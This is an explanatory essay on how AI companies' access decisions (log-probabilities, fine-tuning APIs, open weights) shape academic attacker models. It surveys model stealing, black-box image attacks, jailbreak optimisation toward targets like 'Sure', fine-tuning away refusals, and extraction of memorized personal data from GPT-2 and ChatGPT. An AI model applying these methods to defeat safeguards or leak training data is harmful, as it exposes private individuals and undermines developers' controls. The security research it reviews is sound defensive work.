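# How AI companies' release decisions shape the attackers that academic security research studies

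## Threat models and the levels of access to an AI model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Its older branch concerns classifiers, programs that sort images, emails or files into categories, and inputs altered to make them sort wrongly. Much of the field has since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Others plant instructions in web pages or emails that a model will read, or try to find out what a model's training data contained. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 preprints on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

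The attacker in this research is usually imaginary. Researchers decide what the attacker can see and do, and their results depend heavily on that decision. Companies that develop models make a similar decision about real people. They may let customers read only a model's answers, or they may publish its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Over the past ten years, companies have opened some kinds of access, narrowed others and withdrawn a few. The attackers that researchers imagine have also changed, and the question is how far the changes in access explain this.

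### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list the first three in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. The attacker's resources matter more for language models than they did for images. Image researchers traditionally limited the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that no human checks what goes into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little from hiding the changes. They instead propose limiting how many times the attacker may run the model.

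For example, an attacker's goal might be to get a refund for something she never bought from a shop whose customer-service chatbot can issue refunds. She knows which company's model the shop rents, but she has not seen the instructions the shop wrote for it. Her capabilities are those of any customer, so she can type into the chat window but cannot access the order database. Her budget is one evening and perhaps 200 messages before the shop blocks her account. A defense that forces her to send 50,000 messages to succeed will stop her. But if the company publishes the model's weights, she can make most of her attempts on her own copy of the model, where the shop can't see them, and send the chatbot only the messages that worked, so the defense may fail even though the shop has changed nothing.

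Researchers do not agree on how to measure an attacker's budget. Jain and colleagues allowed 513,000 evaluations spread over two models, the same number as the attack they were defending against. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations needed to produce the target's answers, compute any gradients, run a second model that proposes prompts and run a third that judges the results. This makes very different attacks comparable, but it does not account for reuse. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks copied from the internet would count as an attack that required no computation.

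### Four levels of access

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, she also has the weights and can compute gradients. Commercial products have offered several levels of access, from black-box to white-box.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker gets only the model's text output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access each one needs, and lists manual attacks, automated searches without gradients and transfer attacks as possible at this level. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops her prompt on a surrogate model that she holds herself, then uses it on the target. But she lacks a measure of progress on the target, because when two prompts fail, the wording of the refusals seldom shows which one came closer to succeeding.

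Log-probabilities give her that measure. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Some APIs, the programming interfaces through which customers use a model on the company's computers, return the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to begin with "Sure". Her first prompt gives that word a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a reworded prompt gives it 1 in 1,000. She will almost certainly read a refusal both times, but the log-probability has risen by 2.3, so she keeps the second prompt and rewords again. For a longer target text y₁, y₂, … after a prompt x, she tries to make this sum as small as possible:

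−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

This is the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that developers minimize when they train a model.

The token probabilities available to an attacker depend on the product. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohere and GooseAI returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens, and other companies returned none. If the attacker's target token, such as "Sure", ranks 500th, a top-20 list omits it. Another API setting, logit bias, lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, so an attacker can use it to push a hidden token into the list.

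A fine-tuning API gives the attacker more access. The company trains its model on examples that the customer uploads, but keeps the weights private. The attacker can use this training to change the model's behavior, including its refusals. Such services also report a training loss on the uploaded examples. Labunets and colleagues showed that this loss can serve as a noisy substitute for log-probabilities that the API no longer returns.

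At the last level, open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. An attacker can compute gradients to estimate which substitutions at each position in her prompt would lower the loss most, instead of guessing. She can also read the model's internal activations and train away its refusals, after which, as Jain and colleagues remark, she doesn't need a jailbreak. Nobody logs her queries, and the company cannot take the model back. Attacks on text still take a lot of computation, even with gradients. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a 20-token suffix, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

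These levels describe access to a model, but a production service also includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs and limits on what each account may do. Someone who has a model's weights may know nothing about the filters used in the commercial service. With text-only access, an attacker interacts with the model and filters together and, as Casper and colleagues point out, cannot study them separately.

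### The unsettled meaning of "gray-box"

Gray-box access is anything between black-box and white-box access. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defenses against backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker implants during training), defines it this way. Most papers use the term more narrowly, and in different ways.

Papers disagree about what separates grey-box from black-box access. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, asked whether an outsider could estimate, for example, the share of women among the patients whose conversations were used to train a medical chatbot. Their grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how many examples, and she holds similar data of her own, but the API returns nothing extra to her. Labunets and colleagues call an attack gray-box when it uses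 log-probabilities or a fine-tuning loss. Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who sees the scores of every possible token as black-box, in a subcategory "with logits". Papers even label the same product feature differently. *TASO* (2025) describes OpenAI's top-20 log-probabilities as black-box access, while *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks through OpenAI's log-probabilities as grey-box.

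Researchers disagree on whether fine-tuning access is black-box, gray-box or white-box. Labunets and colleagues call access to a fine-tuning API gray-box. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies their attack as black-box. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, and their table of techniques excludes it from ordinary grey-box access.

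The confusion over what "grey-box" means is not new. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) assumes a grey-box attacker who knows the model and the defense, while the grey-box attacker in *DAFAR* (2021) knows the model but not that a defense exists. Carlini and colleagues had written in 2019 that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

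Loose labels can distort results. *SoK* (Suya, 2023), a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that papers using that label assumed different attacker knowledge. Sorting them by what the attacker knows revealed stronger baselines, which challenged earlier claims to the best result. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of methods for deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data, uses gray-box to mean that the attacker holds part of the data, and warns that some work presented as black-box is really gray-box. The term also obscures whether the company controls the attacker's access, which is the distinction that matters most for the influence of products. A company can quickly stop providing log-probabilities but has no control over an attacker's collection of similar medical records.

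### Worst case and realism

Researchers judge a threat model by two standards, and the two often conflict.

The worst-case standard goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a defense should work even when the attacker knows its design. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) applied it to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows which learning algorithm is running and how it operates. Obtaining the trained model is harder, and the paper argues separately for assuming that the attacker has it. The principle alone does not settle whether an attacker should have the weights, since cryptographers do keep keys secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of a large model seem to fall short of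 the first condition, because replacing them means training again.

The case for assuming an attacker with full knowledge is mainly efficiency, because a defense that survives such an attacker will also survive one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. This reasoning depends on a good test, though, since some defenses merely spoil the gradients, so that a gradient attack fails where plain queries would have succeeded. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) concedes that perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic an assumption but keeps it because it gives a lower bound on how well a classifier performs under attack. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defenses, apply the same worst-case standard to computing power. They write that a defense offers no real computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it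 in 24 hours.

A realistic threat model reflects the access attackers have today. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness "too high a bar" in many scenarios and concentrate on an attacker who lacks the weights and key parts of the defense. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) modeled network defense as a game and found that a defender who optimizes against the worst case can do worse than one who prepares for the most probable case. Real attackers also often use cruder methods than the attackers researchers imagine. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimization.

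Researchers who aim for realism study an attacker who has only the access that customers have. That attacker changes with every release, so companies influence what these researchers study, whether or not the researchers intend it. The other standard assumes an attacker who already knows everything, so it isn't affected when a company adds a setting to its API.

### How a release can reach research

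AI companies shape academic security research most obviously by selling models that researchers can then attack. Results against a product that millions of people use attract attention.

A release can also give researchers a tool for studying attacks. Jain and colleagues tested their defenses on small models with public weights, such as Vicuna and Guanaco, which few people would consider valuable targets. These models were useful because anyone could compute gradients on them, and the attack under study had used the same two models to build prompts that also worked on ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues observe that most academic evaluation of AI systems has historically relied on models with openly available parameters, data and methods.

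Lastly, release decisions give researchers an argument that an attack is realistic. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), on recovering hidden prompts, defends its threat model as consistent with OpenAI's API, citing logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. Researchers can use the same kind of argument when studying defenses. Jain and colleagues explain their choice of a gray-box attacker by "the parameter secrecy of ChatGPT". They also use ChatGPT in that paper to paraphrase suspicious prompts before passing them to another model.

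### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect that a release influenced research, and the weakest. If papers on an attack appear soon after a company releases a feature, the feature may have prompted them, but so may other events that year. The timing is stronger evidence when a paper names the feature it relies on, though the researchers may still have had the attack first and then looked for a product to justify it.

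The strongest evidence that a release decision shaped research comes from what researchers do after a company removes a feature. Work that stops probably depended on the feature, while work that continues unchanged may have cited it only for convenience. Researchers may also look for a substitute. Labunets and colleagues, for example, write that vendors had reduced access to log-probabilities, and they used the fine-tuning API to get a similar signal. Google then blocked this method in April 2025 by restricting the training settings that customers could choose.

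An argument that an attack is practical can also become outdated when the access it relies on is withdrawn. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, dated October 2026, cites OpenAI's log-probabilities as proof of practical relevance and runs its test on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. By November, *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's API, listed GPT-4o for shutdown in January 2027. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

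Factors other than companies' release decisions could explain which attackers academics study. Jain and colleagues estimate that attacks such as GCG take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, which would push university groups toward small models whoever released them. Shared benchmarks also shape research. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of backdoor defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, a pattern that no company's product explains. Reviewers' tastes may also matter. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) suggests that academic incentives favor a new attack over an improved defense.

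These explanations are hard to separate from the influence of releases. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agents, models that use tools and act on their own, and found that 56 dealt with attacks on the model's inputs. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that happened to exist early and partly to such attacks needing only an API. The early benchmarks are a rival explanation, but API access is itself the result of a company's release decision. Cost also depends on releases, because a small model is cheap to attack with gradients only after somebody has published its weights. A cost explanation would still predict a gradual drift toward whatever is cheapest, while dependence on one company's feature should show up as work that starts suddenly, names the feature in the paper, and stops or needs a workaround when the company withdraws it.

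## The first prediction services and the rise of black-box attacks, 2016 to 2018

Until about 2016, most attacks on image classifiers assumed white-box access. Researchers trained their own networks and used the gradients to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. A stop sign altered this way still looks like a stop sign to a person, but the network may classify it as a yield sign.

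White-box access suited this work because the researchers' question gave them no reason to treat the weights as secret. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts that the researchers who drew attention to adversarial examples in 2014 wanted to know which features of an image a deep network had learned to rely on, and had not set out to study attackers. They expected to have to change an image visibly before the network changed its answer.

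Commercial services gave researchers models whose weights really were secret. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload a table of data, trained a model on it, and answered queries to that model through an API. Amazon and Google did not let customers download the models trained on their own data. Clarifai and Google's Cloud Vision offered ready-made image classifiers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, compared five services that trained models for customers and found that all but one, PredictionIO, returned the predicted class along with a confidence score, which is usually the probability the model assigns to its answer.

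### Copying a model from its confidence scores

Confidence scores help an honest customer decide which predictions to trust. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can use them to copy the model.

For logistic regression, a simple and very common kind of classifier, this takes only school algebra. The model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker can reverse the conversion:

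ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and the API returns p, so each query gives her an equation in which only the weights and the constant b are unknown. Suppose the model has two features, and she sends (0, 0) and gets back 0.50. Since ln(0.50/0.50) is 0, b must be 0. She sends (1, 0) and gets 0.73, and ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so the first weight is about 1. For (0, 1) she gets 0.27, so the second weight is about −1. She can now compute the model's answer to any input without paying for another query.

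Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, that meant 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so an attacker can cheaply copy a model that was expensive to build.

Other kinds of model took more work. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of the inputs tested. A decision tree, which sorts an input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point, has no equation for an attacker to solve. But each end point tends to have its own confidence score, so the attacker can map the tree by changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to change. BigML made this easier by accepting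 inputs with missing features and listing the features the tree had used. This reduced the number of queries needed to copy a credit-risk tree from 1,722 to 1,150.

On Amazon's live service, the researchers copied a handwritten-digit classifier using 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. They had trained all the target models in their own accounts, so they copied no one else's product, and they reported the attacks to the companies in February 2016. Researchers later used the scores that language models returned in a similar way.

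A company can make the scores less precise, but small reductions don't help. BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, though it still did far better than an attack using labels alone.

### The cost of returning only labels

Suppose the two-feature model returns only a label: "yes" when p is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The query (1, 0) produces a "yes", which is consistent with countless pairs of weights, so the attacker has to look for the boundary where the answer flips. She takes one input that gets a "yes" and one that gets a "no", tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. Ten queries locate a point on the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. She needs two such points to draw the line, so the attack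 takes about 20 queries instead of three. Even then she doesn't learn how confident the model is, because weights of 2 and −2 would produce the same labels as 1 and −1.

Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy their logistic regressions this way, 50 times as many as with scores. Training a copy on labels collected near the decision boundary took only 827 queries, and the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs. Neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, and the researchers doubted that stealing one would save money. Withholding scores therefore protects large models better than small ones.

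Random queries may also expose the attacker. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, argues that they look nothing like legitimate inputs, so a service could spot them even if the attacker used many accounts and sent only ten queries from each.

### Surrogate models and MetaMind

An attacker who only wants a classifier to make mistakes doesn't need an accurate copy of it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* on MetaMind, a service that trained deep networks for customers and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a network on them and revealed nothing about it except its accuracy.

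They then took the attacker's role, asking MetaMind to label 150 other digit images and training a surrogate model on the answers. They used the surrogate's gradients to shift each image in a direction the surrogate was sensitive to, asked MetaMind to label the shifted images, and trained again. The collection doubled in each of six rounds, which implies 9,600 queries in total. Finally, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and sent the resulting images to MetaMind, whose network misclassified 84.24% of them, even though the surrogate was right on only 81% of normal digits. In a second run, they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 queries, and MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the attack images.

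*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to Amazon and to Google's Cloud Prediction service, whose training techniques the researchers did not know when they began. Papernot and colleagues report that after 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. Choosing queries more efficiently raised Google's rate to 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

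The task was easy, which makes these rates less alarming than they look. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and the attack could shift every pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, a visible change that still leaves a digit readable. The attacker also had some digits to start from and knew that the model classified digits. Biggio and Roli object to describing such attackers as having no knowledge, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

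### Partial scores and Google Cloud Vision

Surrogates are less reliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that only 18% of the images in an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai produced the intended label. They worked without a surrogate and estimated the gradient from the attacked model's scores. Changing one color value of one pixel at a time would take 536,406 queries to estimate a single gradient for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to the whole image, subtracted the same noise from the original, and compared the intended label's scores for the two versions. Twenty-five such pairs, or 50 queries, gave an estimate good enough for one step of the attack.

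They then asked what real services would let an attacker see, and gave a product as an example of each of three restrictions. They counted the queries on a network on their own computers, not on the products.

| Product given as the example | What the attacker sees | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's detector of "not safe for work" images | All probabilities, at a price per query | 11,550 | 99.2% |
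| Google Cloud Vision | Scores for the top classes only | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Google Photos | Ranked labels without scores | 2.7 million | 90% |

Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the attack using full probabilities would cost about $22, and the attack using only labels would cost about $6,500. A commercial system might also block an account long before the millionth query, a possibility covered in surveys of practitioners.

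Cloud Vision posed a problem that researchers hadn't faced with their own models. It returned a list of labels whose length varied from image to image, with scores that did not add up to one, and Google published no full list of the possible labels. An attacker who wanted Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers "dog" had no score to improve if "dog" wasn't on the list for that photograph. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, adjusting the image at each step to keep "dog" on the list. The final image looked like the skiers, and Cloud Vision labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The researchers do not report how many queries this took.

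*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, described this as the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. In the 2018 version, the researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier algorithm for an attacker who sees only some of the scores. Of the assumptions in this period, this one can be traced most clearly to a product, because the attack's design follows from the way Google formatted its answers.

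For the label-only case, the researchers had to create their own score. They added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. Each measurement took 50 queries, which explains much of the increase to 2.7 million queries.

### Attacks that need only the final label

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found another way to attack a model using only its labels. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, which can be pure noise. It then takes small random steps toward the original picture, keeping only the steps that leave the model still wrong. The image moves along the model's decision boundary until it is nearly indistinguishable from the original.

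The method found changes about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a standard image network. A leading white-box attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. An attacker who accepts larger changes can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the image was clearly recognizable to people as a cat, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

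Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognized brands and one that recognized celebrities. These were harder to fool than the laboratory networks. Most of the successful images needed much larger changes, some with slightly visible noise. The paper gives no query count for these attacks.

Clarifai returned confidence scores for the brands and people it identified, but Brendel and colleagues withheld them from their own attack. Papernot and colleagues had done the same with Amazon's probabilities. In both cases, the label-only attacker had less information than a paying customer. Papernot and colleagues justified this attacker by writing that adversaries "more often have access to labels than probabilities". That was true of MetaMind, but the comparison by Tramèr and colleagues shows that it was false of most prediction services that year. Brendel and colleagues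 likewise wrote that real applications rarely expose scores, but their examples were autonomous cars, face identification and voice assistants, which neither group attacked.

Black-box attacks would have been useful for testing defenses even if prediction services such as Clarifai and MetaMind had never existed, because they expose defenses that only spoil the gradients. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust, had at first appeared to cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on a distilled network for handwritten digits, and it succeeded with changes only slightly larger than those needed on an ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues had also defeated distillation with a surrogate model.

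### Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

Black-box attackers existed before the prediction services. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in security and so among the first targets. Spammers have never had the filter's weights. They send a message and see whether it arrives, which *Security Theater* (2018) describes as a black box with a yes-or-no answer.

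In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticized earlier work for making "the unrealistic assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier". They worked out how to reverse-engineer a simple spam filter by querying it and observing only the labels. They also studied attacks that add common words from normal email to a spam message until the filter lets it through. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), their attacker had to guess these words or discover them by querying the filter.

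In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended this theory to a broader family of classifiers. They proved that an attacker can find a message that the filter will accept and that is close to the one she wants to send, without reconstructing the filter. The number of queries she needs grows only polynomially with the number of features. They also explained how a spammer could make these queries, by opening a dummy account with a public email provider and sending the test messages to herself.

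Surrogate models have a similar history. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first published in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files under several assumptions about what the attacker knew. Biggio and Roli, who worked on it, say it showed that an attacker can train a surrogate on similar data and that attacks developed against the surrogate usually work on the real detector too. They consider the later use of surrogates against deep networks a rediscovery.

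The researchers of 2016 knew at least some of this work. Tramèr and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's method to test what an attacker could do with labels alone, and the figure of 2,050 queries comes from that test. The black-box threat model therefore predates the services, which added new targets, prices that researchers could quote, and confidence scores, which the earlier theory had not assumed. Brendel and colleagues point out that the query methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues apply only to linear and similarly simple classifiers, so attacks on deep networks required new methods, with or without an API.

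But the older work also depended on products, because even in 2010 the attacker had whatever access a company gave the public. The dummy account works because email companies let anyone sign up, and the spammer sees only labels because an email provider has no reason to show her a score.

Later research continued on both score-based and label-only attacks. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the score-based attack to fewer than 20 lines of code and again used Cloud Vision as a real-world test. *ADBA* (2024) still assumes that the attacker sees only labels, and compares its query count with those of four other methods on six well-known image networks. The largest reduction in queries came from combining them with surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates to change Cloud Vision's top label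 on 91 of 100 images. It needed an average of only 2.9 queries per image because most of the computation ran on the surrogates, which the attacker already held.

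## Models with known training data and research on privacy attacks

Attacks on the privacy of training data are harder to score than the classifier attacks of 2016 to 2018, where anyone could see whether the model had labeled a stop sign as a yield sign. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to output text that it memorized during training. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to decide whether it was in the training data. To find out whether either attack worked, a researcher has to check the training data, which most companies keep secret.

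Privacy research also depends on whether a company discloses its training data, which is a separate decision from releasing the weights. Suppose a model outputs a name and a phone number. If a researcher finds them together on a web page, the model has probably memorized them. If she finds nothing, the model may have invented them, or it may have memorized a document that she can't see. The weights can't tell her which, because they contain no list of the training documents. Several well-known models, including Meta's LLaMA, have public weights but undisclosed training data.

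### Extraction from GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, saying that people might misuse the larger ones to produce misleading text. It released the others in stages, ending in November 2019 with the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It never released the training data, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

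*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorized some passages of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that a model like this would memorize very little, since on average it predicts new text almost as well as it predicts its training text, which suggests that it learned general patterns instead of particular pages. The paper's attacker sees only the model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns to text. She generates a large amount of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the passages that the model seems to have memorized.

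To pick them out, she can use perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + …])

If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does "I love you" repeated fifty times. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the same text. The repeated phrase compresses well, which explains its low perplexity. A stranger's fax number is hard to compress, so if it has low perplexity, it was probably in GPT-2's training data.

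The researchers also compared the largest GPT-2 with two of the smaller versions. OpenAI had trained all the sizes on the same data, and smaller models memorize less, so a text that only the largest model predicted well was a good candidate for memorized text. These two comparisons found 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as unique identifiers, while the zlib comparison found one. The researchers could compare the models because OpenAI had by then published every size.

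The researchers generated 200,000 samples by each of three methods and ranked each set by six measures. They took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations and searched for them on Google by hand. They then sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which checked them against the original training data. This confirmed that 604 candidates, about a third, were memorized. In the best combination, 67% were. Most of the memorized passages were news headlines, log files, licenses and similar text, but 46 contained people's names outside of news stories, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details.

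The final check was possible only because OpenAI cooperated, and two of the paper's twelve authors worked there. The secrecy of the training data also helped, because the researchers could not accidentally tailor their attack to it. They could run the experiment because GPT-2 was downloadable, but to argue that their attacker was realistic, they pointed to its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered commercially through an API.

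### What public training data revealed about the attack

The 604 passages were about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Other researchers had meanwhile found that many language models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 preceding tokens. Either the extraction attack was weak, or it worked but nobody could check enough of its output to notice.

Earlier researchers had underestimated how well their attack extracted training data, because they had to check candidates by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by running essentially the same attack on nine models whose developers had published the training data. They generated a billion tokens from each model and used an index to look up the output in the training data automatically, counting a success only when at least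 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. Each model yielded between 365,479 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences.

To test models with secret training data, Nasr and colleagues built a substitute for that data. They merged four large public data sets into nine terabytes of text and counted any 50-token match between a model's output and this text as memorized, reasoning that a model is very unlikely to reproduce so long a passage by chance. They found 165,628 distinct memorized sequences in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output.

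When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs from ChatGPT, they found 150 of them on the web, but only 70 were in the nine-terabyte substitute. The counts for models with secret training data are therefore lower bounds, and differences between two such models may partly reflect how closely each one's training data resembles the substitute.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed to leak almost no training data. When Nasr and colleagues ran the older attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to memorized sequences, less than for any open model they tested. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar OpenAI model without the chat training, reached 0.85%. This suggested that ChatGPT had memorized just as much and that its chat training was hiding it.

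The researchers then found a type of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its original training data. Roughly 3% of the tokens it produced were memorized text, about 150 times the rate under the older attack, which ChatGPT had answered in its normal manner. This comparison does not measure how often ordinary users receive memorized text. For $200 in API fees, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of them.

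Public data even helped the researchers discover the attack. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that one of them noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, but the team didn't understand it until July 31, when they found that long stretches of the output matched the Pile, a public data set they had used before. Nasr and colleagues note that other people came across the same behavior in early August but did not realize they were looking at training data.

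The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30 and published on November 28, after a standard 90-day wait. In December, the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), raises the count to 27,171 passages and says that the attack no longer works.

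The researchers had pointed out in 2023 that blocking one kind of request leaves the memorized text in the model. In the 2025 version, they extracted it a different way, using OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train the model to stop responding like a chatbot. This took 1,000 examples and cost $3. Afterwards, 16.9% of the output tokens belonged to memorized sequences that were not in the examples. The same method also worked on GPT-4, which had resisted the earlier attack. It cost $30, and the corresponding rate was 11.4%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro leaked much less. The researchers used a version of the original attack on it, spent $113, and recovered text from 23 documents.

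An attacker who wants a particular document has a harder task than the attackers described so far, who accept whatever text comes out. After further fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 produced at least 50 tokens of correct continuation for about 4% of the book excerpts that the researchers tried. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data, so the success rate on books that the model was trained on may be much higher.

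### Pythia, the Pile and membership inference

Membership inference is harder to check than extraction, which produces text that someone can search for. A membership inference attack produces only a yes or a no, so to score it a researcher needs some texts that were certainly in the training data and others that certainly were not.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has published both language models and the data it trained them on. In 2020 it released the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and other text, with a portion set aside for testing. It later trained the Pythia models on the Pile, in a range of sizes, and published their weights, largely so that researchers could study how models memorize and how they change with size. To test a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, a researcher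 can mix 1,000 texts from the training portion with 1,000 from the portion set aside and measure how well the attack separates them. Customers of OpenAI and Google cannot run this test on those companies' training data. Pythia and the Pile became the standard test bed for membership inference because they made the test possible, although few people would want to attack Pythia outside of research.

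Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, and the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They explained that a model with a huge data set is trained on each text only a few times, so any one text leaves little trace. They added that the same passages appear in many places, which blurs the line between texts inside and outside the training data. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that security research on language models is making no real progress, give the example of a model that can recount the plot of *Harry Potter*, which may have been trained on the novel or only on reviews and the Wikipedia article.

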